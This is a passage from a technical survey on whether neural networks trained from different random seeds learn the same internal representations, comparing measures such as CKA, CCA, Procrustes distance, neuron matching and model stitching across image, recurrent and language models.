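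Cloos and colleagues measured the disagreement on synthetic data with 40 examples and 20 features. They generated ten random datasets and made ten copies of each with increasing noise, which gave 100 pairs ranging from identical to nearly unrelated. Different variants often gave quite different scores for the same pair, and a simple change of scale could not convert one variant into another. When a measure's name omitted the kernel, the estimator or the form of the result, the same name covered code that gave inconsistent scores. The small sample probably exaggerates the effect of the estimator, but many of the code packages offered only a few of the variants, and often not the same ones.

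Printed formulas for linear CKA also vary. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) squares the norms in the denominator, and *The Curse of Low Task Diversity* (2022) leaves the norm in the numerator unsquared. Both may be errors in the text that never affected the code. But if implemented as printed, the first formula would give layer X a similarity to itself of 0.0001 and the second would give 0.01, when the correct value is 1.

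## The case that different seeds learn different representations

Most of the evidence that networks trained from different seeds learn different representations comes from tests simpler than CCA or CKA. Researchers take a neuron, or a group of neurons, in one network and look for a counterpart in the other. If the two networks had the same features in a different order, nearly every neuron would have a counterpart.

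### Neurons without a counterpart

Li and colleagues ran this test on their four ImageNet classifiers, which were almost equally accurate. The networks follow AlexNet, a 2012 design with five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, and three further layers. For each pair of networks, Li and colleagues computed the correlation between every channel in one and every channel in the same layer of the other, using activations over the validation images and all positions. They then paired the channels in two ways. In semi-matching, each channel in the first network is paired with the channel in the second that correlates with it most, so several channels can share a partner. In matching, each channel has its own partner, and the pairing maximises the total correlation.

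Semi-matching is the more generous method, yet in conv1 its correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. The best pairs were almost perfect copies. The worst involved features that one network had learned and no single neuron in the other represented. The deeper layers matched less well:

| Layer | Neurons with no counterpart correlated above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| conv1 | 17% |
| conv2 | 37% |
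| conv3 | 63% |
| conv4 | 92% |
| conv5 | 75% |

Correlation can miss nonlinear relationships, so Li and colleagues repeated the pairing with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about another's, whether or not the relationship is linear. The results were similar, and seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same. Features that recurred across networks could still differ greatly in strength. In conv2, a channel that responded to horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8 in one network, while similar channels in two others averaged about 27. In the fourth network, no such channel was among the eight most active.

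These networks were fairly narrow. A wider layer might have room for every useful feature, and all seeds might then learn the same set. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested this with pairs of ResNet-20 image classifiers at up to 32 times the standard width. In each layer, they found the best one-to-one pairing of neurons between the two networks and averaged the correlations. The average hardly changed with width, and at all but the narrowest widths it was lower for two trained networks than for two untrained ones.

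This result also changes how to interpret Ainsworth and colleagues' finding that, after reordering neurons, the error does not rise along the line between the weights of two CIFAR-10 networks. Brown and colleagues found that the rise in error shrinks with width even without reordering. Averaging a trained network's weights with random ones also does less damage in wide networks. They concluded that wide networks tolerate noise in their weights better, so the lack of a rise in error between two networks overstates how well their neurons match.

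A mismatch between neurons would matter less if the neurons were arbitrary axes. To test whether they are, Brown and colleagues took a convolutional network with 92 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. They went layer by layer, applying a random rotation just before the nonlinear function, freezing the layer and retraining the layers above it. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as it did when the frozen layers had random weights. The choice of axes therefore matters, but each seed seems to find its own good axes.

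However, the rotation in this experiment came before the nonlinear function, which then discarded different parts of the signal. The next layer's weights could have exactly undone a rotation applied after that function. The experiment therefore shows that the axes affect what a layer can compute, but not that the next layer needs its input in particular axes.

### Groups of neurons without a counterpart

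Two networks could encode the same information even if few of their neurons match individually. Li and colleagues suggested, for example, that one network might represent faces with six neurons and another with five. Every combination of the six would have an equivalent combination of the five, but a one-to-one pairing would match one of the six with an almost unrelated neuron.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, developed a test that allows for this. Let S be a group of neurons in one network and T a group in the same layer of the other. The two groups form an ε-approximate match if

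dist(z_s, span(T)) ≤ ε‖z_s‖ for every neuron s in S, and

dist(z_t, span(S)) ≤ ε‖z_t‖ for every neuron t in T.

Here z_s is the neuron's column in the activation matrix, span(T) is the set of all weighted sums of the columns in T, and dist is the distance from z_s to the nearest of those sums. With ε = 0.1, each neuron in S must match some weighted sum of the neurons in T to within a tenth of the length of z_s, and vice versa. The test uses weighted sums because the next layer also takes weighted sums of its inputs.

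Combining two matches always gives another match, so there is a single largest match that contains all the others. Wang and colleagues find it by elimination:

1. Put all the neurons of the first layer in S and all those of the second in T.
2. Remove from S every neuron that T cannot reproduce within ε.
3. Remove from T every neuron that the remaining members of S cannot reproduce within ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full pass removes nothing.

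The procedure never removes a neuron that belongs to a match, because the neurons that reproduce it also remain. The similarity score is the fraction of neurons across both layers that remain at the end. In the previous section's example, layer X has columns 10u₁ and u₂, and layer Y has columns 10u₁ and u₃. The procedure removes u₂ and u₃ and keeps the two 10u₁ neurons, so the score is 0.5.

Wang and colleagues applied the test to VGG and ResNet networks, two families of convolutional image classifiers, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In each experiment they trained networks from five seeds and averaged the similarity score over all pairs, with little variation between pairs. The similarity was very low in most convolutional layers, and almost zero in deep networks. They also looked for matches that could not be broken down into smaller ones, and found that hardly any consisted of a single neuron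 or a small group.

Layers near the input and the output sometimes scored higher, but Wang and colleagues did not think this was a sign of shared learning. Two accurate networks must give nearly the same outputs, which requires the layers just before the output to be similar too. Consistent with this, VGG networks with relatively low accuracy on ImageNet showed no such similarity near the output. Near the input, both networks receive the same images, and each filter has so few weights that its possible outputs occupy a low-dimensional space. For example, a 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, so before the nonlinear function, any 27 independent filters can be combined to reproduce every other filter of that size, whatever the networks have learned.

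### Where the runs separate

If two runs end with different representations, they must separate at some point in training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when this happens. They made two copies of a ResNet-20, slightly changed the weights of one, and removed every other source of randomness, training both on CIFAR-10 with the same images in the same order. The copies finished identical without the change, but with it they usually had similar accuracy and different weights. The researchers then measured the barrier between the copies, which is the largest rise in loss along the straight line from one set of weights to the other.

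At the start of training, changing the weights by 0.01 per cent of their initial size was enough to produce a large barrier. Changing a single weight was also enough, even though this disturbs the network less than the random variation that computer hardware introduces. The same changes had much less effect after 0.5 per cent of training, or about 125 of 25,000 steps. Halfway through training, only changes of about 10 per cent of the weights' initial size produced a barrier.

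Reordering the neurons did not lower these barriers. Kwok and colleagues say a better matching method might, but think this unlikely because the same method does lower barriers between networks with unrelated starting weights. They also compared the last block of the two copies using the angle form of linear CKA. Earlier and larger changes produced larger angles, and copies with larger angles tended to have higher barriers. Combining two copies' outputs improved accuracy more when the angle was larger, which suggests that the copies had learned different things.

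The experiment shows that nearly identical starting weights do not guarantee the same result. It does not measure how far apart independent seeds end up, because the copies began with the same weights. Pretraining can change how sensitive networks are to small differences. When Kwok and colleagues took a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, a similar image set with 100 classes, and trained it further on CIFAR-10, changes of up to 1 per cent left no measurable barrier. For some language tasks, however, longer pretraining made the networks more sensitive.

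Brown and colleagues found that a network's early layers influence what the rest of it learns. They trained one network, copied its first few blocks of layers into a second, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from a new random start. Freezing only two blocks made the neurons of the two networks match significantly better, in both a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a transformer trained on ImageNet. Much of the mismatch in later layers may therefore come from differences in the first few layers.

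### Different mechanisms in recurrent networks

When neurons in two image classifiers don't match, it is hard to tell whether the networks solve the task in different ways. This is easier to tell in small recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at each time step, because researchers can often work out how these networks solve a task. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical training settings found qualitatively different solutions to the same task, and that these solutions fell into a handful of classes.

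Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied this on a much larger scale in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained 3,400 networks, with 50 random starts for each condition, on four tasks: remembering the latest signal on several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating sine waves, and tracking a position from movements. They trained each network until it reached the error threshold for its task.

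Huang and colleagues compared networks by fitting a linear rule to each that predicts its next state from its recent ones, then measuring the difference between two networks' rules after rotating them to match as closely as possible. This distance has no fixed scale, so they also measured it between two halves of a single network's recorded activity. For the simplest version of the memory task, this gave a 95 per cent interval of 0.011 to 0.013. Across the tasks, distances between different networks were on average about ten times as large as these same-network values. Sampling noise therefore can't explain the differences between networks, but the ratio doesn't measure how much of their mechanism two networks share.

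The variation also depended on task difficulty and network size. Networks trained on harder tasks had more similar patterns of activity over time but less similar weights, while larger networks were more similar in both. SVCCA scores did not follow the same pattern, possibly because SVCCA treats each moment as a separate example and does not measure how one state leads to the next. Huang and Rajan (2026), in a later account with the same title, advise researchers looking for shared mechanisms to use larger networks, harder tasks or penalties that simplify the weights.

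Other work on recurrent networks found more agreement. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports that ordinary training tends to find prototypical solutions to standard neuroscience tasks. To find others, the researchers had to penalise each new network when a linear map could predict its activity from that of earlier networks. The alternatives also worked, and some did better under difficult new conditions. This suggests that a task can have many solutions that changing the seed does not find. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found partial agreement between runs. Networks trained on the same task developed several internal structures, but in most runs the neurons behind one of the rhythms remained relatively independent of the others.

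### Different dictionaries for the same network

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) is not further evidence of this kind, though it resembles it. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They matched the features of the two autoencoders one to one, once using the weights of the encoder, which detects the features, and once using the weights of the decoder, which rebuilds the activations from them. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

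Two autoencoders trained from different seeds on a layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, shared only 30 per cent of their roughly 131,000 features. Two smaller autoencoders trained on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model shared 42 per cent. When nine seeds were used on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Autoencoders with more features overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap.

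But both autoencoders in each pair described the same network, so the 30 per cent measures the instability of the tool, not a difference between networks. This instability also makes comparisons across seeds harder to interpret. If researchers fitted a new dictionary to each of two networks and 30 per cent of the features matched, the networks might still be identical. McCann avoided this by moving a single dictionary from one network to another.

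### Whether exact matching is too strict

The main reply to the case for different representations is that exact matching, whether of neurons or subspaces, may be too strict a test. Wang and colleagues themselves left open whether their networks had learned completely different representations or whether subspace matching was a poor measure of similarity.

The test can fail by giving a low score when small unshared components are spread across many neurons, as the example layers X and Y show. If Y is rotated by 45 degrees, its neurons become (10u₁ + u₃)/√2 and (10u₁ − u₃)/√2. Linear CKA with X is still 0.9999, but both neurons of Y now contain a little of u₃, which X cannot reproduce, and the error is just under 10 per cent of each neuron's length. With ε = 0.05, the procedure removes X's weak neuron, then both neurons of Y, and finally X's strong neuron, which no longer has a match. The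 score falls from 0.5 to 0, although the layers still share the pattern that accounts for 99 per cent of their variance. With ε = 0.1, the score would be 0.75.

Li and colleagues found some support for this reply in their own networks. They trained a linear map to predict each channel of one network from the channels of another, with a penalty that pushed most of the map's weights to zero. In conv1, the map used an average of 4.7 channels to predict each target, with an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In conv2, it used an average of 2.5 channels, with an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372. They also found groups of different sizes that responded to the same thing, such as four channels for green objects in one network and three in another. They concluded that the networks share small subspaces but not the particular neurons that span them.

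The support is weaker than it first appears. Under the heaviest penalty, the map could predict very little, and its error was about 0.5 in every layer. By that standard, even the unpenalised prediction for conv2 missed most of the target. For conv3 to conv5, the unpenalised errors were between 0.43 and 0.48. Li and colleagues could not tell whether these layers were unique to each network or whether training had failed to find the best map. In conv4, a mild penalty lowered the error from 0.478 to 0.423, which is some sign that training had failed, because the unpenalised map could have used the same weights.

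Some of the evidence for different representations does not depend on exact matching. Linear CKA ignores rotations, and Huang and colleagues allowed for the best rotation, but both still found differences between runs. CCA, which ignores any invertible linear map, also gave low scores in the layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues found that the block structure of very large networks, a long series of layers that all look alike, is unique to each model. So runs can differ by more than a change of axes. The claim that they have almost nothing in common is harder to defend, because it relies on a test in which a rotation alone can lower the score from 0.5 to 0.

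## The case that different seeds learn the same representation up to a rotation

A test that matches neurons or subspaces exactly can miss agreement between seeds whose representations differ by a rotation, so researchers who think that seeds agree allow for a rotation before comparing. They claim that if X and Y are the centred activations of the same layer in two seeds, then Y is close to cXQ for some scale c and some rotation or reflection Q. Both networks would then place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart, and only the coordinates would differ.

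Finding the best Q for a given pair of layers is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Kornblith and colleagues give the solution: a singular value decomposition splits XᵀY into UΣVᵀ, and the best choice is Q = UVᵀ. With no change of scale, the squared difference that remains is

‖Y − XQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 × (sum of the singular values of XᵀY)

For the example layers X and Y, which share their strong pattern, this is 101 + 101 − 200 = 2. For X and Z, which share only their weak pattern, it is 101 + 101 − 2 = 200. Two layers with nothing in common would give 202. Agreement up to a rotation therefore depends mainly on the strong directions, and two seeds can come very close to it even if their weak directions have nothing in common.

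### Shared directions behind unrelated neurons

In the SVCCA paper's toy regression, layers from two networks agree although their neurons look unrelated. Each network received a single number and learned to output four simple functions of it. Raghu and colleagues compared the last of four hidden layers, which had 200 neurons, in two networks with different random initialisations, and found that the leading pairs of SVCCA directions nearly coincided.

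CCA searches for the combinations that match best, so a few close pairs would not mean much if the networks made little use of them. Raghu and colleagues tested this by projecting a layer onto its leading SVCCA directions and discarding the rest. In the toy network, 30 directions gave an output very similar to that of all 200 neurons. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the first 25 directions of a 512-neuron layer gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer, with no retraining. When Raghu and colleagues kept individual neurons instead, chosen either at random or by how active they were, they needed far more than 25 to reach that accuracy.

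The directions came from a comparison of two seeds, so most of what each network used was also present in the other. This does not yet show agreement up to a rotation, because SVCCA ignores any stretching of the directions it retains. A perfectly matched pair of directions could account for much of the variance in one network and little in the other.

### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. The network has eight convolutional layers, an average-pooling layer and an output layer, and the copies averaged 89.4 per cent accuracy. For each layer of one network except the output layer, the researchers looked for the most similar layer in another. They counted the match as correct if the two layers had the same position, and averaged the results over all the networks. With nine layers to choose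 from, guessing would be right about 11 per cent of the time.

| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 of the median distance | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 | 80.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% |
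| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| Mean CCA | 1.4% |

Linear HSIC is linear CKA without the normalisation, so most of CKA's success depends on that step. Without it, layers with large activations score highly against almost anything. A measure that gave the same layer the highest score every time would match PWCCA's 11.1 per cent. Mean CCA did much worse than guessing, which suggests that it systematically gave the wrong layers the highest scores. Kornblith and colleagues also tried other truncation thresholds for SVCCA, but none revealed the order of the layers.

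No layer in this test was wide enough for width alone to explain these failures. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many independent neurons as there are examples, because combinations of that many neurons can reproduce any pattern over the examples. According to the layer sizes in their paper's appendix, the widest layers have 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 neurons, while the CIFAR-10 training set, which they used for the comparison, has 50,000 images.

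Width could still have put CCA at a disadvantage. If the directions of two layers are unrelated, their mean squared canonical correlation is on average about the width of the wider layer divided by the number of examples. This average is 0.33 for any comparison involving one of the two widest layers, but 0.05 for a comparison between the last two convolutional layers, which have 2,304 neurons each. A late layer could therefore score higher against an early layer than against its counterpart.

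The results for Transformers, in which all the compared layers have the same width, fit this explanation. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten models to translate English into German and compared the 12 sublayers of their encoders, the part that reads the English sentence. They used 75,804 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and recorded activations at four points in each sublayer. Guessing would be right about 8 per cent of the time, and every measure did much better:

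| Measure | Correct sublayer found, lowest to highest of the four points |
|---|---|
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 89.1–98.1% |
| PWCCA | 87.0–96.1% |
| Mean CCA | 85.3–94.9% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 75.9–89.5% |
| Linear CKA | 73.6–95.6% |
| Linear regression | 36.9–83.7% |

Mean CCA was more accurate than linear CKA at three of the four points. This strengthens the case for agreement, because finding a correspondence between seeds no longer depends on using CKA. It also makes CCA's failure on the image networks weak evidence that their seeds differ.

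### What a correct match proves

A match is correct if the corresponding layer scores higher than the other eight, even if its score is low. If corresponding layers scored 0.3 and all other pairs scored 0.2, the accuracy would be 100 per cent. The 99.3 per cent accuracy therefore doesn't measure how similar the two seeds' representations are.

The test also assumes that networks trained from different seeds should learn similar representations. Kornblith and colleagues designed it on that basis, as a sanity check for similarity measures. If the networks learned unrelated representations, a good measure would fail the check, and researchers who relied on the check would choose a worse measure.

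Even so, the result is informative, because no measure could find the right layer 99.3 per cent of the time if corresponding layers had nothing in common. But some of what they share may come from the architecture. Even before training, layers at the same position have the same resolution and respond to image patches of the same size. Kornblith and colleagues found that trained networks are much less similar to untrained networks than to each other, so training does matter. They did not report how often the test would succeed on untrained networks.

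Networks trained from different seeds also arrange the images within each class somewhat similarly, so their similarity does not come only from separating the classes. When Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA separately on the images of each class and averaged the results, the scores were similar to those for all images together. The similarity was limited mostly to the directions with the largest variance, and in the average-pooling layer it covered about 10 of the 64 dimensions.

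### Stitching two networks together

If two seeds have the same representation in different coordinates, the upper layers of one network should be able to use the lower layers of the other once something converts the coordinates. Lenc and Vedaldi proposed a test of this kind, called stitching, in 2015. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used it to compare seeds. Their procedure has four steps:

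1. Train two networks, A and B, and freeze their weights.
2. Replace the first few layers of A with the same layers of B.
3. Insert a small connecting layer at the join, and train only that layer on the original task.
4. Subtract A's error from the error of the stitched network. The difference is the stitching penalty.

In convolutional networks, the connecting layer applied the same linear map to the channels at every position in the image. Bansal and colleagues tested pairs of seeds from six architectures on CIFAR-10, including residual networks of several widths and depths and a vision transformer. Wherever they joined the two networks, the error rose by no more than about 3 percentage points. Networks trained on separate sets of images gave a similar result. On ImageNet, they joined networks trained with labels to networks that had learned their features without labels, and the error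 rose by at most about 5 points.

CKA gave less consistent results. Bansal and colleagues report that, for networks that differ only in initialisation, CKA varies across architectures and can be as low as 0. They suggest that features the task does not need affect the score. For example, adding 1,000 columns of random numbers to a layer would lower its CKA with the original, but a connecting layer could give those columns zero weight. Stitching penalties are also easier to interpret, since a penalty of 3 points means swapping the layers lowers accuracy by 3 points.

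A trained connecting layer might compute features that the lower layers are supposed to supply. Bansal and colleagues therefore kept it linear, and also stitched the lower layers of an untrained network to the upper layers of a trained one. The penalty was high, especially at deep layers, so the connecting layer could not build useful features from the untrained layers' output.

Even with that control, the connecting layer may convert good features into something the second network would never normally produce. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found signs of this in small residual networks. They fed the output of a late layer of one network into a much earlier point of another and still got high accuracy, although layers so far apart should not have the same representation. They suggest the connecting layer finds a different representation that happens to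 give similar results.

The way researchers train the connecting layer may be responsible. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes task loss matching, which adjusts the layer until the stitched network performs well, from direct matching, which minimises the distance between the converted activations and the second network's own. Bansal and colleagues used task loss matching. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that this method often rated a layer as more similar to another layer of the same network than to itself. The paper attributes this to unusual activations that improve accuracy, and found no such problem with direct matching.

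Low stitching penalties are therefore good evidence that each seed's layers contain the information the other network needs, in a form that a linear map can convert. They are weaker evidence that the two networks do the task in the same way. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) points out that the map only has to produce a few activations sufficient for the right behaviour. Low penalties also don't show that the representations differ only by a rotation, because the connecting layer could stretch some directions and discard others.

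### Why hard tasks might force agreement

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) give a reason to expect separate runs to agree. The harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size has to solve it, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike. They developed the theory to explain why artificial networks resemble brains, but the theorems also apply to two seeds of one network.

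Yamins and Nayebi call two layers weakly aligned if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) converts one layer's values, taken just before the nonlinear function, into the other's. They call two layers strongly aligned if their individual neurons match, apart from order and scale. Strong alignment is stricter than agreement up to a rotation in that it requires individual neurons to correspond, but looser in that it allows matched neurons to have different scales.

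Their first theorem is that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every neuron that the task uses in the earlier layer has its own counterpart in the other network. A ReLU neuron counts as used if its input sum is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. Such a neuron bends the next layer's response where its sum crosses zero. An invertible affine map can't remove the bend, so the networks can match at the next layer only if their neurons bend its response in the same places.

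The number of matched neurons depends on the difficulty of the task. Suppose a network of that design needs at least m used neurons in a layer of width d to reach a given loss. If the first network reaches that loss, at least m of the layer's d neurons must have a match. For example, if the task requires 384 used neurons in a layer of 512, at least three quarters of the layer's neurons must have a match.

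A second theorem assumes that the networks agree only at a late layer. If every earlier layer is minimal (roughly, none of its neurons is redundant), strong alignment spreads backwards from layer to layer. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. The exceptions take up zero volume in the space of possible weights.

Whether this applies to trained networks depends on several assumptions. Training might favour the exceptional weights, although Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason to think so. The agreement at the late layer is also never exact, and in the approximate version of the theorem the bound on the squared error is multiplied by a constant for each layer back. If that constant were 4, the bound would grow by a factor of about a million over ten layers. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the constants for real architectures, so the guarantee may be very weak in a deep network.

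Minimality is the most doubtful assumption. Yamins and Nayebi argue that m/d is probably not tiny in practice, because larger models keep improving and so seem to use their extra neurons. They propose measuring m/d by pruning networks or retraining them with narrower layers. But the theorems predict matching neurons, and most channels in the deeper convolutional layers of Li and colleagues' networks had no close counterpart, so at least one of the assumptions must fail badly in those networks.

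Yamins and Nayebi also show that two networks can compute the same function and still have a CKA score near zero. Suppose two neurons respond in uncorrelated patterns of equal variance. One network has M copies of the first neuron and one of the second, while the other network has one copy of the first and M of the second. Each network divides a neuron's outgoing weight equally among its copies, so the outputs are identical. An invertible linear map converts one hidden layer into the other, but

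linear CKA = 2M/(M² + 1)

The score is 1 with M = 1, about 0.20 with M = 10, and 0.02 with M = 100. Two layers can therefore compute the same function from the same features without agreeing up to a rotation. This does not contradict the theorems about minimal networks, because the copies are redundant.

A high linear CKA score is more informative than a low one. Yamins and Nayebi prove that as the score approaches 1, the two layers get closer to differing only by a rotation and a single change of scale. A low score could mean that the layers have different features, or the same features in different proportions.

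If the function does not fix these proportions, something in the training must fix them. Shi and colleagues prove this for a linear autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input using only linear functions. Its output layer can undo any invertible map of the hidden layer, so many hidden representations work equally well. The training procedure determines which one a run reaches, and therefore whether the distances between inputs agree across runs. Shi and colleagues also tested trained networks that did not meet the theorem's conditions, and several of their predictions failed.

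### Nine language models and a rotation

McCann ran the most direct test of a rotation by moving a sparse autoencoder from one model to another among nine Pythia seeds. McCann, an independent researcher, worked alone on consumer hardware and presented the work in a paper and a forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026). The code is public, and McCann set the thresholds for success before looking at the results. In the post, McCann invites others to check the findings, particularly the claim that the rotations are random.

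Each model has 70 million parameters and a residual stream with 512 dimensions. At seven points along the stream, McCann fitted the best rotation between a reference seed and each of the others. Explained variance measured how well the reference seed's autoencoder reconstructed the other seeds' activations, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than using the mean activation. It averaged between −2.11 and 0.75 without the rotation, depending on the point, and was between 0.85 and 0.99 with it.

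The fitted rotations looked like random draws from all possible rotations. Their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, compared with 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. So the coordinates of one seed's residual stream don't correspond to those of another's. This fits Yamins and Nayebi's theory that matching axes appear inside a Transformer's blocks but not in its residual stream. But random-looking rotations don't show that the seeds learned the same representation, because the best rotation between two unrelated sets of activations could look just as random.

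The evidence for agreement is the reconstruction score, which is a lenient test. In a much smaller model that McCann trained to match brackets, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98. Rotated activations from other seeds scored only slightly higher, between 0.976 and 0.990. A high score may therefore require little more than a similar covariance.

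McCann also ran a stricter test of whether each feature in the autoencoder responds to the same pieces of text in both seeds. In the Pythia models, the average correlation was below 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. The share of features with a correlation above 0.5 ranged from 15 to 51 per cent. McCann calls the remaining difference second-order, but a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in a feature's response.

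The bracket-matching models also differed in how much they relied on each component. After aligning the models, McCann used one model to predict how much removing each component would harm another model. The correlations between predicted and measured effects were between 0.52 and 0.69, well below the threshold of 0.99. McCann has not tested models with 10 billion parameters or more, and says the rotation account would be wrong if fitting a rotation failed to improve reconstruction between two models of that size.

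## The case that a similarity score must be checked against what the networks do

The evidence that networks differ and the evidence that they agree come partly from different measures, which can give conflicting results for the same pair of networks. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, showed this with five pairs of BERT language models. BERT dates from 2018, and the version they used has 12 hidden layers of 768 neurons. The two models in each pair differed only in their pretraining seed. Ding and colleagues ran the same sentences through both models, measured the distance from each layer of the first to every layer of both, and averaged the distances over the five pairs. For PWCCA and linear CKA, the distance was 1 minus the similarity score.

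According to PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. According to CKA, it was closer to the other model's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own. Procrustes distance gave a result in between, in which changing the seed altered the representation less than moving four or five layers did. A researcher who used only PWCCA would conclude that different seeds produce quite different representations, the opposite of what a researcher who used only CKA would conclude.

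Ding and colleagues proposed judging a similarity measure by its sensitivity and specificity, as one would a medical test. A sensitive measure responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and a specific one ignores changes that don't. PWCCA seems to lack specificity by this standard, because changing the seed affects its scores so much. But that conclusion depends on assuming that seeds make no important difference, an assumption Kornblith and colleagues also built into their layer-matching test.

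### Deleting principal components

To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of a BERT model's last layer one after another, starting with the smallest. At each stage they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that receives only the layer's activations, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probe's accuracy started at 80 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. They then measured how much they had to delete before the distance from the intact layer exceeded the distance between the same layer in models trained from two random seeds.

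| Measure | Components deleted by that point | Probe accuracy by that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

At CKA's threshold, only about 23 of the 768 components remained, and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. PWCCA detected the damage first, even though it had the largest distance between seeds to exceed, relative to its distances between layers.

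A small CKA distance between seeds is therefore weaker evidence that the networks learned similar representations. Two seeds could differ by as much as an intact layer differs from a badly damaged one, and the CKA distance between them would be about as small.

### Rank correlations with behaviour

These two tests depend on intuitions about which changes matter, so Ding and colleagues replaced them with a general procedure:

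1. Collect a set of representations that differ in some respect, such as the seed or the layer.
2. Choose a behaviour that can be scored, such as probe accuracy, and take the best-scoring representation as the reference.
3. For every other representation, record its distance from the reference and the difference between their scores.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the distances and the differences. It is 1 if the two put the representations in the same order, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

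They applied it to BERT models and to ResNet-14 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Besides probes, they used accuracy on unfamiliar data: sentence pairs designed to mislead models, and CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as added noise or altered contrast. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, except for PWCCA on images, where the layers had more neurons than there were examples.

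| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: pretraining seed and layer | Probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: pretraining seed and layer | Probe, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: pretraining seed and deleted components | Probe, film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | Misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
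| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet: seed and layer | Probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| ResNet: seed and layer | Probe, house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| ResNet: seed | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

Procrustes always performed close to the best measure, whereas CKA did poorly when components were missing and PWCCA did poorly when the layer varied. Ding and colleagues also computed the two plain CCA averages, which did far worse than PWCCA.

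The high correlations in the top rows provide little evidence about seeds. Probe accuracy depends strongly on the layer and only weakly on the seed, so a measure can score well in those rows by tracking depth. The rows in which only the seed varies are more relevant, and their results are mixed.

The results in the fine-tuning row partly vindicate PWCCA. The 100 models all started from one pretrained BERT and then learned, with different seeds, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but on pairs with misleading word overlap their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. PWCCA distances tracked these differences in accuracy best, even though Ding and colleagues computed the distances from ordinary sentences. So some of PWCCA's sensitivity to the seed, which looked like a fault in the first test, reflects a real difference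 in behaviour.

No measure did well when the networks were trained from scratch with different seeds. With a correlation of 0.06 or 0.04, the measured distance between two image classifiers gave almost no indication of how differently they would handle corrupted images. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these sets, or that it is harder to account for pretraining and fine-tuning together.

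They explain Procrustes's steadier results with a simple case in which two layers have the same principal components but different singular values, say 10 and 1 in one layer and 10 and 3 in the other. CCA is unaffected by this difference, so its distance is 0. After both layers are scaled to the same overall size, the CKA distance is 0.003 out of a possible 1, and the squared Procrustes distance, here the sum of the squared differences between singular values, is 0.037 out of a possible 2. As a share of its range, the squared Procrustes distance is about six times as large as the CKA distance.

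### The ReSi benchmark

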